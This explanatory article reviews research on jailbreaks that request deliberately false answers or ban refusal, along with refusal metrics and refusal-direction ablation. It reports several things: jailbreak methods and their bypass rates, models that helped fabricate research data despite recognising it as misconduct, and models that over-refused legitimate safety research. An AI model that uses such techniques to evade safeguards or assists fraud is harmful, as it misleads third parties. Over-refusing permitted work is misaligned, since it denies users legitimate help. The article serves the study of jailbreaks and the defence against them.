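# Instructions to invent answers and pressure to comply: how they can lower refusal in language models

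## Refusal, abstention and jailbreaks: the terms and measures

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train their models to decline certain requests, including those for help with crime or violence. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request because answering would be harmful or against policy. A jailbreak is a prompt, or an intervention on the model itself, that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

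Many jailbreaks hide what the user is asking for. Some state the request openly but ask for a deliberately made-up answer or forbid the model to decline. Similar instructions appear in ordinary use, when people ask chatbots for fiction or companies tell customer-service bots to always give an answer. Whether and how these instructions weaken refusal of harmful requests depends first on where refusal comes from.

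### How training produces refusal

During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large and varied body of text, and it acquires most of its knowledge this way. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen material, so that it follows instructions and behaves safely. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, describe the usual safety methods as fine-tuning on human preferences and on feedback from AI systems. When a rater compares two replies to a harmful request, the rater prefers the one that declines, and training makes such replies more likely. Training also penalises the model for refusing harmless requests, so it has to learn to distinguish them from harmful ones.

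Refusal is a tendency the model learns from examples, not a rule written into it to block requests. After some prompts, the tokens that begin a refusal are much more likely than those that begin an answer. Other text in the prompt can shift those probabilities.

### "I won't" and "I don't know"

A model may also abstain, which means declining because it lacks the knowledge or because the question has no answer. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) illustrates this with two questions in the same form, one about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and one about who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. The second question is harmless, but the model has no author to name. More knowledge can remove the reason for an abstention but not the reason for a refusal, which typically withholds something the model could supply.

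Knowledge-based and safety-based refusals are hard to tell apart by their wording. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built pairs of prompts around shared templates, such as a question about how to find someone's phone number. If the person is fictional, the model should say it has no such information. If the person is real and the number is private, it should decline for privacy reasons. Either reply might open with "I can't provide that".

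Automatic scoring can also fail to separate safety refusals from admissions of ignorance. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) detected "I don't know" answers with a list of phrases that includes "can't", "cannot" and "unable", all of which could also appear in a safety refusal. Terms vary between papers too. Itai and colleagues call every kind of withholding "abstention", including safety refusals, while *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) uses a scoring guide that counts both "I do not know" and replies that talk about safety rules as "refusal". A "refusal rate" can therefore measure how often a model declines for safety reasons in one study and how often it admits ignorance in another.

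Developers have also trained abstention less thoroughly. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centric models, says one reason is that most benchmarks score only correct answers, so models can gain points by guessing but not by abstaining. In the report's tests of factual questions, two of the three frontier models almost always guessed when they could not answer correctly. The Jais 3 models mostly abstained, so training can change how often models guess.

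### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations of why jailbreaks work, and later research still starts from them.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model towards several goals (predicting text, following instructions, staying safe) and a prompt can bring those goals into conflict. Suppose a developer has trained a maths tutor never to give away final answers, and a pupil asks for 17 × 24 and says the reply must be a single number. The tutor has to break the format to avoid writing 408. Training has rewarded it both for following formats and for withholding answers, so its reply depends on which tendency is stronger.

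Mismatched generalisation can occur without such a conflict. Pretraining covers far more than safety training does, so a model has abilities that its safety training never addressed. If every example that taught the tutor to withhold answers used ordinary digits, a pupil who writes XVII × XXIV may well get CDVIII, because the model learned Roman numerals in pretraining but was never trained to decline questions written in them.

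Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful prompts from safety tests by OpenAI and Anthropic. Without any attack, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 and Claude none. When the researchers added rules that excluded the usual phrasing of a refusal, GPT-4 answered eight and Claude five. When they reversed the rules to encourage apology and caution, neither model answered any. The difference therefore came from the content of the rules and not merely from the extra text, and this is what competing objectives would predict.

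To test mismatched generalisation, they encoded the requests in Base64, a scheme that represents data as a string of letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 3% and unclear replies to 91%, mainly because it could not read the encoding. The more capable model was more vulnerable because it could do more things its safety training had not covered.

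Those percentages come from 2023 models and are now only of historical interest. The explanations have lasted better, although *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called them "a prominent hypothesis" and noted that the specific reasons for many failures remained poorly understood. An instruction not to refuse is almost by definition a case of competing objectives. A request for a made-up answer is harder to classify, because it might set obedience against safety or might be a kind of request that safety training rarely included.

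### Four instructions that are easy to confuse

Suppose that someone asks a model for the capital of Ostrenia, a country that does not exist, and adds one further sentence.

| Instruction | Sentence added to the question | Room left for "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence to guess | "If you're not sure, a best guess is fine." | Yes |
| Request for a false answer | "Make up a capital that sounds real." | Yes, but it would miss the point |
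| Ban on saying "I don't know" | "Don't tell me that you don't know." | No |
| Ban on refusing | "Don't turn this request down on principle." | Yes, read literally |

A licence to guess permits an uncertain answer but still allows the model to decline. A typical result is a hedged guess, such as "perhaps Selmport, but I cannot confirm that the country exists". Researchers score such replies differently. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* counts any specific name as a hallucination, however tentative. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), a study of how AI agents report on failed tools, separates answers that carry a warning from fabrications, which carry none. Explicit permission to decline can also affect how often a model abstains. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) gave models a medical transcript with no usable information. One small model, Llama-8B, abstained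 in 91% of cases when the prompt allowed abstention, but in 58% when a plainer prompt did not. Six other models barely changed.

When a user requests a false answer, an invented capital satisfies the request. It becomes a fabrication when the model presents it as real, whether or not the user asked for invention. The task is easy with Ostrenia because there is no true capital to give by accident, whereas a model asked for a false but plausible value of 17 + 24 has to avoid 41. In *Large Language Models Are Involuntary Truth-Tellers*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2024) turned requests of this type into a jailbreak.

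If a prompt bans "I don't know", the only correct reply about Ostrenia's capital, the model can only invent a capital or disobey. The ban can also be implicit. *PhantomFill* (2026) studied forms with required fields, which leave no place to admit ignorance.

Taken literally, a ban on refusing applies to "I won't" and leaves the model free to say "I don't know". It changes nothing when a model is asked about the invented country Ostrenia, because the question gives no reason to refuse. Real prompts seldom separate the two behaviours. "Do not decline" covers both, and *The Compliance Trap* (Kumar, 2026) tested an instruction that forbade refusing and claiming insufficient information in the same sentence. Compliance pressure here means a ban on either behaviour, with or without a threat. If a model under such pressure stops admitting ignorance about invented countries, it has lost abstention,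 but only a test with harmful requests can show whether it has also lost refusal.

### Three measures

The bypass rate is the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse, whatever the quality of its answer. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get an answer rated fully harmful by a judge, usually another language model. Zhou and colleagues report both. They detect refusals with a list of stock phrases. GPT-4 scores each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as success.

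Ten imaginary replies to ten harmful requests show how far apart the two numbers can lie:

| Number of replies | Content | Refusal? | Harm score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | The model declines | Yes | 1 each |
| 1 | The model repeats the request in other words | No | 1 |
| 1 | The model lectures on safety | No | 1 |
| 3 | The answer is vague or incomplete | No | 2, 3 and 4 |
| 2 | The answer is full and specific | No | 5 each |

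Seven of the ten are not refusals, so the bypass rate is 70%. Two score 5, so the attack success rate is 20%. The average harm score is 2.4.

Gaps of that size, and larger ones, occur in practice. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models (models whose internal parameters anyone can download) with 50 requests each. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% when every reply without refusal phrases counted as a success, and 2.7% when a judge model assessed the replies. The researchers checked one model's final replies and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English. They call both the 96.0% and the 2.7% attack success rates, but the 96.0% is a bypass rate, which many older jailbreak papers also reported.

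Phrase lists also misclassify some answers as refusals. A fully harmful answer cannot also be a refusal, so the attack success rate should never exceed the bypass rate. Yet when Nguyen and colleagues used persuasion on the model Vicuna, the phrase list counted 46 successes out of 50 and the judge model counted 50. Either the phrase list misclassified four answers as refusals, or the judge model wrongly scored some responses as fully harmful.

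There is a further reason to expect a gap. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that earlier evaluations overstated the success of jailbreaks, because prompts that get past a model's safety training also tend to make its answers worse. With a request for a false answer the difficulty is sharper still. A model that did as it was told would produce a reply that is no refusal and is also wrong. Even a careful judge can miss this. The scoring formula that Nguyen and colleagues took from Souly and colleagues gives zero to refusals and otherwise combines two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how specific the answer is ($s$) and one for how convincing it is ($c$):

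$$z = \frac{s + c - 2}{8}.$$

Neither rating is a rating of accuracy. A detailed, persuasive and entirely false answer can get the full score of 1.

The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate, since many studies count a request as a success if any one of several tries works. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. At $p = 0.01$, that chance is about 60% for 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 100 times each without a jailbreak. For every request, at least one reply lacked a refusal phrase, and for half of the requests, the judge model rated the selected reply a success. Attack success rates are therefore comparable only if the judge, the threshold and the number of tries are the same.

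The resistance rate, a measure of abstention, is the share of questions about invented things on which the model declines to invent an answer. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) measured its complement, the share of replies that do not abstain, on more than 60,000 terms and names they made by recombining parts of real ones, such as "pericline circuit" and "Octave of Florian". When they asked six models directly whether the thing existed, the resistance rate was 83.8%. When they asked what it meant, which presupposes that it exists, the rate was 66.6%. Differences between models were larger, with rates of 92.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.7% for Gemma 3.

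A high resistance rate can come from indiscriminate caution. Jung and Gonen found that models which often abstain on invented concepts also tend to abstain on real ones. Itai and colleagues guard against this by also reporting the over-abstention rate, the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that some models which extract facts well from a document still invent answers about things it never mentions. When the user has asked for an invented answer, a low resistance rate may show only that the model followed the instruction.

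### Activations, probes and the refusal direction

All three measures are based on text. To find out why a model refused or failed to refuse, researchers examine its internal computations. As a model processes a prompt, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that Itai and colleagues studied, has 36 layers and activations of 2,560 numbers. Each activation can be pictured as a point in a space of 2,560 dimensions.

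A probe is a small classifier that reads some property off these points. The simplest kind multiplies the activation $x$ by a list of weights $w$, adds a constant $w_0$ and squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot x + w_0).$$

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained probes on the activations of five models to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed before the model began its response. Accuracy was above 80% for three of the models and at least about 70% for the other two. When the researchers tested the probes on a type of attack left out of the training data, average accuracy usually dropped below 70%, often below chance. This is evidence against the idea that all jailbreaks work through the same internal change. It also means that a result about one jailbreak may not apply to a request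 for a false answer.

A probe shows that information is present in the activations. It does not show that the model uses it. For that, researchers change the activations and see whether behaviour changes, a technique called steering. A common way to find the direction of change is the difference in means, the average activation on refused prompts minus the average on answered prompts:

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{refused}} - \bar{x}_{\text{answered}}, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

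Here $\hat{r}$ is the same arrow scaled to length 1. Steering adds a multiple of it, and ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

$$\text{steering: } x' = x + m\,\hat{r}, \qquad \text{ablation: } x' = x - (\hat{r}\cdot x)\,\hat{r}.$$

In a simplified example, each activation has only two numbers. Two refused prompts lie at (5, 4) and (7, 6), with an average of (6, 5). Two answered prompts lie at (2, 1) and (4, 1), with an average of (3, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives $r$ = (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8). A prompt's position along this direction is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The refused prompts are at 6.2 and 9.0 and the answered ones at 2.0 and 3.2, so a probe with a cut-off at 5.1, halfway between the two averages, classifies all four correctly.

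Steering the answered prompt at (2, 1) with $m = 5$ moves it to (5, 5), raising its position along the direction from 2.0 to 7.0, well among the refusals. Steering the refused prompt at (7, 6) with $m = -5$ moves it to (4, 2), at position 4.0, below the cut-off. Ablation instead moves the refused prompt from (7, 6) to (1.6, −1.2), at position exactly 0, without changing its position perpendicular to the direction. If the model then refuses what it used to answer, or answers what it used to refuse, the direction has a causal effect on refusal.

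Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced the refusal direction in this form in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. They kept the one direction, out of many candidates, that best removed refusal when ablated and best caused it when added, with little other effect on the model.

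Arditi and colleagues repeated the procedure on 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablating the direction made them refuse far fewer and write unsafe text. Adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers scored refusal phrases and unsafe content separately, a distinction similar to the one between bypass rate and attack success rate.

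Building the ablation permanently into the parameters of Qwen 7B raised the attack success rate from 7.0% to 79.2%. For Llama-2 7B, the rate reached only 22.6% with the model's default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) and 79.9% without it. So text in the prompt still affected the attack success rate after the direction was removed.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) notes that later researchers have steered safety refusal with a set of directions, rather than the "single direction" in the title of Arditi and colleagues' paper. The direction found also depends on the prompts used. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful and harmless instructions from separate collections, which differ in topic and style as well as in harm, so the average reflects all of those differences. Itai and colleagues built pairs that share a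 sentence template and differ only in the part that should make the model decline. Directions from these pairs changed the model's behaviour more than directions from separate collections did.

Even with matched pairs, it can be unclear what a direction represents. Arditi and colleagues averaged over harmful and harmless prompts, rather than over refused and answered ones. If a model refuses every harmful prompt and answers all others, the two groupings are identical, so the resulting direction could represent the model's recognition of harm, its decision to refuse, or a mixture of the two. The groupings differ for successful jailbreaks, in which the model answers a harmful prompt.

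## Why a request for a false answer may look harmless

Zhou and colleagues built a jailbreak that asks for false answers. They argue that a model that refuses a harmful question will usually respond if the user asks for a false answer to it, because the request does not seem to seek anything true and so does not seem dangerous. They also claim that the answer tends to be true anyway. That claim needs separate evidence, and their explanation of why the model fails to refuse could be right even if the answers were not true.

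### The argument step by step

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the explanation is:

1. A model refuses a harmful request because a true answer would help someone do harm.
2. A request for a false answer does not seem to seek a true one.
3. A false answer would do no harm.
4. So the model treats the request as harmless and does not refuse it.

Zhou and colleagues state every step of their argument except the premise that a false answer would do no harm. They rely on it when they write of "a truthful (and harmful) answer", as though truth and harm always went together. Their argument is about how a model classifies requests, so it could be correct even if false answers do a great deal of harm. In that case, the model would be misclassifying some dangerous requests as harmless.

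Suppose a pupil asks the maths tutor, whose developer trained it never to give away final answers, for a wrong value of 17 × 24 that looks right. If the tutor withholds the correct answer, 408, only because revealing it would spoil the exercise, it has no reason to refuse to say 398. But it might also say 398 because its training never included pupils who ask for wrong values, or because it mostly does what pupils tell it to do. The reply would be the same in each case, so we can't tell from it why the tutor complied. And if the pupil wants to slip 398 into a classmate's answer key, the wrong number would cause the harm.

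### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested three closed models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro) and two open-weight models (Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B), all from 2023 and 2024. They took 160 harmful requests from two standard collections, 50 from AdvBench and 110 from HEx-PHI (ten for each of its 11 categories of prohibited use).

Each prompt stated the harmful request openly and asked for a false answer that would convince a non-expert. It also supplied a setting, such as a work of fiction, and a purpose that sounded legitimate. The researchers wrote three combinations of setting and purpose, tried all three on every request and kept the reply with the highest harm score.

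The table shows bypass rates for these prompts, direct requests and two other jailbreaks. DeepInception wraps the request in layers of fiction. ArtPrompt hides a key word in a picture made of text characters, which the model has to decode.

| Model | Direct request | Request for a false answer | DeepInception | ArtPrompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
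| GPT-4 | 0% | 96.3% | 100% | 98% |
| Gemini-Pro | 8% | 82.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Vicuna 7B | 4.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 46.3% | 58.1% | 82.5% |

For the three closed models, the figures for direct requests and the other two jailbreaks come from earlier papers, so the conditions may not match exactly. Keeping the best of three replies also makes the attack look more effective. If each version got past Gemini-Pro 44% of the time, independently of the others, about 82% of requests would get through in at least one version, which is roughly the rate in the table. Still, three tries cannot explain the whole gap, since a direct request that gets through 8% of the time would get through at least once in three tries only about 22% of the time.

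The results for the other two jailbreaks, DeepInception and ArtPrompt, do not fit the explanation well. Both had higher bypass rates than requests for false answers on GPT-4, Gemini-Pro and Llama 3. DeepInception might work for a related reason, since a story does not claim to be true either. But ArtPrompt asks for a true answer, so apparent falsehood cannot be why models answer it. The three tricks are quite different, yet all had bypass rates above 80% on every model except Llama 3, so a high bypass rate is weak evidence about which feature of a prompt was responsible.

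### Setting, unfamiliar wording or obedience

Zhou and colleagues observed that models answered the requests. They did not ask the models whether the requests were harmful or examine activations, so it is an inference that the models treated the requests as harmless. A model might answer for other reasons. For example, the setting and purpose might make the request look legitimate, safety training might not have covered requests worded this way, or the model might just be following an instruction.

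The setting and purpose are the easiest to check, because Zhou and colleagues removed them. They ran every combination of setting, purpose and demand for a convincing falsehood on a random quarter of the requests, using GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini-Pro. Five of the eight combinations are enough to show the pattern:

| Added to the bare request for a false answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
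| Nothing | 70% | 47.5% |
| Setting only | 55% | 52.5% |
| Purpose only | 72.5% | 65% |
| Demand for a convincing falsehood only | 77.5% | 65% |
| All three | 85% | 77.5% |

A quarter of 160 is 40 requests, so each request is worth 2.5 points, and a rate near 50% has a standard error of about eight points. The drop from 70% to 55% when the researchers added a setting on GPT-3.5 Turbo could easily be chance. The top row is much further from the rates for direct requests than chance would allow. It also owes nothing to the best-of-three rule, because a prompt without a setting or purpose has no variants to choose between. (The bottom row probably owes little to it either. In the main test all 160 requests got past GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a rate of 85% on 40 of them suggests that the researchers counted fewer tries here.)

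They also tried the reverse, adding settings and purposes to direct requests without asking for anything false. In most cases this barely changed the harm scores or the attack success rate. The exception was a science-fiction combination, which worked notably well on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini-Pro. That combination was also one of the three in the main test, so the fiction may explain some of the main result on those two models. But the bare request for a false answer got past both models often enough to show that the setting and purpose don't fully explain the result. They seem to matter far more on Llama 3, where the attack lost most of its effectiveness without them.

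Unfamiliar wording is harder to rule out as an explanation. It would be a case of mismatched generalisation, since safety training contains many direct requests for harmful instructions and perhaps very few for false ones. Zhou and colleagues tested a filter that rejects any prompt to which a small language model assigns a low probability, and it lowered the bypass rates by only 2.5 to 4.4 points. This shows that the prompts are ordinary English, but they could still have been rare in safety training.

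Paraphrasing is more informative. When GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded the prompts before the target model saw them, the bypass rate fell from 96.3% to 65.6% on GPT-4, from 82.5% to 51.2% on Gemini-Pro and from 100% to 71.3% on Vicuna. A reworded prompt should still be a request for a false answer, so rewording should have mattered little if models answered because they had registered that the user wanted nothing true. Zhou and colleagues call the result unexpected and suggest that small shifts in meaning, including in the description of the harmful act, might have affected the models' safeguards. They may be right, but then much of the effect would depend on particular words. Unfamiliar wording would explain that at least as well as a judgement about harm would.

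The remaining alternative explanation is obedience, which would be a case of competing objectives. "Give me a false answer" is an instruction, and the model's tendency to follow instructions may be stronger than its tendency to refuse. The model could then comply even if it doesn't treat the request as harmless.

*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) gives some evidence of a pull toward doing what the user asks. Meguimtsop and Acuna took 32 requests for help with research misconduct and turned each instruction into a question about whether the act would be acceptable. Eight models refused 52% of the instructions and 88% of the questions. A model that answers "no, that would be misconduct" does what the user asked while withholding its help, so the tendency to comply no longer conflicts with the tendency to refuse.

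However, the settings and purposes in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues also added text to the prompt, and on their own they did little. A request for falsehood therefore has some effect that extra text in general does not. Testing whether the falsehood itself matters would require a control that changes the task just as much without making the answer false, such as a demand that the answer rhyme. If rhyming answers also got past GPT-3.5 Turbo 70% of the time, that would count against the explanation. None of the published conditions includes such a control.

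### Llama 3 and the instruction not to lie

Llama 3 refused more than half of the requests for false answers, even counting the best of three versions. Zhou and colleagues read its replies and found that it tended to reject any instruction to create false or deceptive content, harmful or not. It even refused to write a false proof of a mathematical theorem.

Llama 3 may have refused many of the attack's requests because they asked for false content, not because they were dangerous. Its refusal to write a false proof has nothing to do with danger, and a list of refusal phrases counts "I can't help with something harmful" and "I can't write false information" alike. Llama 3 may well have responded no more to the harmful subject than GPT-4 did. The attack's weakness on Llama 3, which does not treat false content as harmless, therefore gives their argument less support than it first appears to.

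The paraphrasing results also suggest this. Paraphrasing lowered the bypass rate on the other four models but raised it on Llama 3 from 46.3% to 63.1%, or 27 more requests out of 160. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the paraphrases often replaced "fallacious" or "fake" with milder words such as "flawed" or "invalid", and they suggest that this made the model less likely to reject false content. If this explanation is right, Llama 3 was responding more to words such as "fake" than to what the user wanted, which was still a false procedure.

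Retokenisation, another defence, keeps the wording but splits words into unusual fragments before the model processes them. It raised the bypass rate on Llama 3 even further, to 73.1%. Zhou and colleagues say it is unclear how models interpret such distorted input, but one possible explanation is that splitting a word like "fallacious" weakens its effect.

Llama 3's behaviour also led the researchers to try a defence in which they extended the attack prompts with an instruction not to lie or make untruthful statements. Across eight wordings of this instruction, the average bypass rate fell from 100% to 12.5% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and to 42.5% on Vicuna.

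If a request for a false answer looks harmless because it seeks nothing true, then a demand for honesty should turn it back into a request for a true and dangerous answer, which the model refuses. The result fits this argument, but it also fits the obedience account. The prompt now contains two contradictory instructions, and the model can avoid choosing between them by declining. It may also decline because the user has told it not to lie, whatever the subject. One could test this by adding the same instruction to a request for a false value of 17 + 24. If GPT-3.5 Turbo declined that as well, its refusals under the defence would not be evidence that it had recognised harm.

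Claude 3 is harder to reconcile with the argument. Zhou and colleagues adapted the attack for it because its developer had trained it to refuse role-play. The new version began with a false proof of a harmless mathematical claim, then asked for a false answer to the harmful request by analogy, and had a bypass rate of 29.4%. This design depends on Claude 3 writing false mathematics, but the model refused about 70% of the harmful requests that followed. A model can apparently be willing to write falsehoods in general and still refuse to write them on a dangerous subject, which the argument does not explain.

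### Newer models and deliberately bad arguments

There appears to be no published replication of this experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The bypass rates above describe models that were replaced long ago, and current models may respond differently.

In the nearest recent test, *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four models to argue badly on purpose by answering a claim with one of three fallacies: pointing to someone else's wrongdoing, attacking the person who made the claim, or raising an irrelevant topic. The 80 claims ranged from "Argentina won the 2022 FIFA World Cup" to "The Earth is flat". Kanke presented them in seven framings, collected 23,990 replies and had two other language models score the replies.

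Most of these claims are innocuous, so the test does not show what happens when someone asks for a false answer to a dangerous question. It does show whether models treat deliberately defective reasoning as harmless. Two of the four did. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 refused almost nothing, even when the user announced an intention to manipulate people. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 the answer depended on the framing:

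| Framing of the request | Claude Opus 4.7 refused | GPT-5.5 refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 37.6% | 32.8% |
| For a political campaign | 85.2% | 100% |
| With a stated intention to manipulate | 66.2% | 99.9% |
| From a debate coach, for students | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Every row used the same claims, and the choice of claim had little effect. Averaged over models and prompts, the refusal rate for individual claims ranged only from 19.3% to 30.3%. The rows differed in the apparent use of the bad argument. Whether these two models treat a request for defective reasoning as harmful depends on that apparent use.

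Kanke warns that the framings differ in several ways at once, including the role, the output format and the stated intention, so the table cannot isolate the effect of purpose. Purpose could still have had a much larger effect in these results than in the ablation on the older models, where adding a legitimate purpose to a bare request for a false answer raised the bypass rate by 2.5 points on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 17.5 on Gemini-Pro.

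Claude Opus 4.7 also refused more often when the claim was factually true (54.3%) than when it was a matter of real controversy (38.7%). In eight replies, it explicitly declined because the claim was true and it would not help deflect from it. Kanke found no such replies from the other three models. Eight replies are very few, but in them the model refused because the answer would depart from the truth, while Zhou and colleagues argue that models answer for that same reason.

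### When the invention is the harm

A false answer is plausibly harmless for some requests. For example, wrong instructions for committing a crime may be useless to the criminal. This is not true when the user wants to deceive a third party. In academic fraud, for instance, invented data do harm because they are false.

Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper*, a Nature news report from March 2026, describes a test of this kind on 13 models, called the Academic Fraud Inclination Metric. Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher working in a personal capacity, and the physicist Paul Ginsparg wanted to know how easily people could get language models to produce papers for arXiv, the preprint server that Ginsparg founded. The test's requests fall into five classes, from an amateur's honest curiosity about physics to deliberate fraud, such as submitting bad papers in a competitor's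 name. Alemi posted the results in January 2026.

When users asked only once, GPT-5 refused or redirected every request. In longer conversations, where the simulated user kept sending simple replies such as asking to hear more, all 13 models eventually helped with at least some of the requests. Those replies gave no new reason to think the requests were harmless. Some of the help was information the user could act on, rather than a finished fake.

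One reply from Grok-4 closely resembles what Zhou and colleagues describe. The user asked for a machine learning paper with made-up benchmark results. Grok-4, which had resisted some of the other prompts, introduced its draft as "completely fictional" and then supplied the fake data. A user who wants to submit the paper need only delete that introduction. Labelling the work as fiction may have made it easier for the model to comply, but one reply is not enough to establish this, and the user had already asked for made-up results.

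Versions of Claude resisted best in this test, and versions of Grok and early versions of GPT did worst. Claude Code, Anthropic's own AI assistant, mostly designed and ran the test, so it is worth looking for other evidence on the ranking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a similar test, with a simulated user at five levels of intent, in which the model began to generate potentially fraudulent content in one of 90 prompts. According to Scientific American, the figure for Grok-3 was more than 30%. These rates count only generated content, so they are not comparable with the result that all 13 models gave some help.

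*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026), a larger and independent test, gave 16 models requests for help with scientific misconduct. Each of its 270 scenarios has four versions, ranging from an open request for misconduct to one that reads like ordinary editing, and a harmless fifth version for comparison. On average, the models refused 79.4% of the most open requests and 28.3% of the most covert. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did relatively well across the versions, which agrees with the ranking in the smaller test. Fabrication was among the categories with weaker refusal.

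Recent models refused four out of five open requests, which counts against the premise that a request looks harmless to them because it asks for something false. These requests also cover plagiarism and breaches of privacy, but many of them ask for something false. Refusal also varied with the user's apparent attitude, though it did not simply increase with the seriousness of the intention. Among the most open requests, models refused 90.5% of those from a naive or misguided user, 76.2% of those that intended outright misconduct and 71.6% of those that presented the misconduct as a practical shortcut.

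Using the same requests, Meguimtsop and Acuna compared those whose output would contain something false or improper with those whose output could be factually correct but would mislead by omission, such as a methods section that doesn't mention synthetic training images. Models refused the misleading omissions about seven percentage points less often, after the researchers controlled for how openly the request was worded, the type of misconduct and the user's intention. The difference is modest and correlational, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if falsehood made models less likely to refuse.

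A request for fake news may also look harmless when it is framed as fiction. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites prompts for another, got models to write fictional news articles that could be used as fake news. According to the paper, models often fail to recognise the harm in such fictional scenarios. This is again an inference from the fact that the models answered.

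### Asking the models directly

By asking a model about a request it answers, researchers can at least partly check whether it failed to recognise the harm. Meguimtsop and Acuna asked each of eight models whether fulfilling a request would involve research misconduct, and gave it the request itself in a separate conversation.

The models identified 91% of the most covert requests as misconduct but refused 33%. They fulfilled 66% of the covert requests they had themselves identified as misconduct. Across all four versions of the requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fulfilled 5.9% of those it had identified as misconduct, and GPT-4o fulfilled 72.5%.

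Judging by what the models said when asked, most of those that answered the covert requests did not take them to be harmless. Someone who saw only the answers could have concluded that they did. Zhou and colleagues draw the same kind of inference, but they did not check it by asking the models.

This result has two limitations. The models also labelled about a quarter of the harmless requests as misconduct, so the question itself seems to make them suspect it. And because the two conversations were separate, a model might recognise misconduct when asked about it but not while editing a methods section. Activations provide more direct evidence because they can show whether a model represents harm while it is answering.

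### The cost of refusing everything false

A developer could train models to reject all requests for false answers, much as Llama 3 tended to do. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this could be the best defence against their attack, but advise against it because it would make models less useful.

A model that refused every request for a false answer would turn away people who want one without meaning to deceive anybody. A teacher writing a multiple-choice question about 17 + 24 needs wrong options, ideally ones that reveal a typical mistake, such as 31, which a pupil gets by forgetting to carry. A logic class needs a bad proof that 1 = 2 so that the students can find the division by zero. A novelist may want a capital for the invented country of Ostrenia, and any answer is false in the sense that no such city exists.

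The debate-coach prompts Kanke used give some idea of how well recent models serve such users. All four models almost always complied, and in 89.2% to 99.1% of cases they named the fallacy alongside the example, as one would want in a lesson. A blanket ban would prevent such answers. But anyone can claim to be a debate coach and then remove the fallacy's name, and Kanke recommends that safety testers use the framing as a probe.

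Refusing whatever sounds deceptive has already hindered research. Anthropic found that its Claude 4.5 models refused around 60% of a set of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research, and Claude Opus 4.6 still refused 14%. In one case, a researcher wanted to make test prompts more realistic so that the model being tested could not detect the test. Claude Opus 4.6 declined, citing deceptive intent, although evaluators need such prompts. Anthropic attributes these refusals to wording common in jailbreaks, including long justifications for why the user needs something. So stating a purpose, which helped get requests past the models of 2024, can also provoke a refusal.

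A general aversion to falsehood does not work very well as a defence. Llama 3 would not write a false proof, yet it answered 46.3% of the harmful requests, and 63.1% after paraphrasing. A ban on false answers would burden the model's users, and an attacker could still get round much of it by using a milder adjective.

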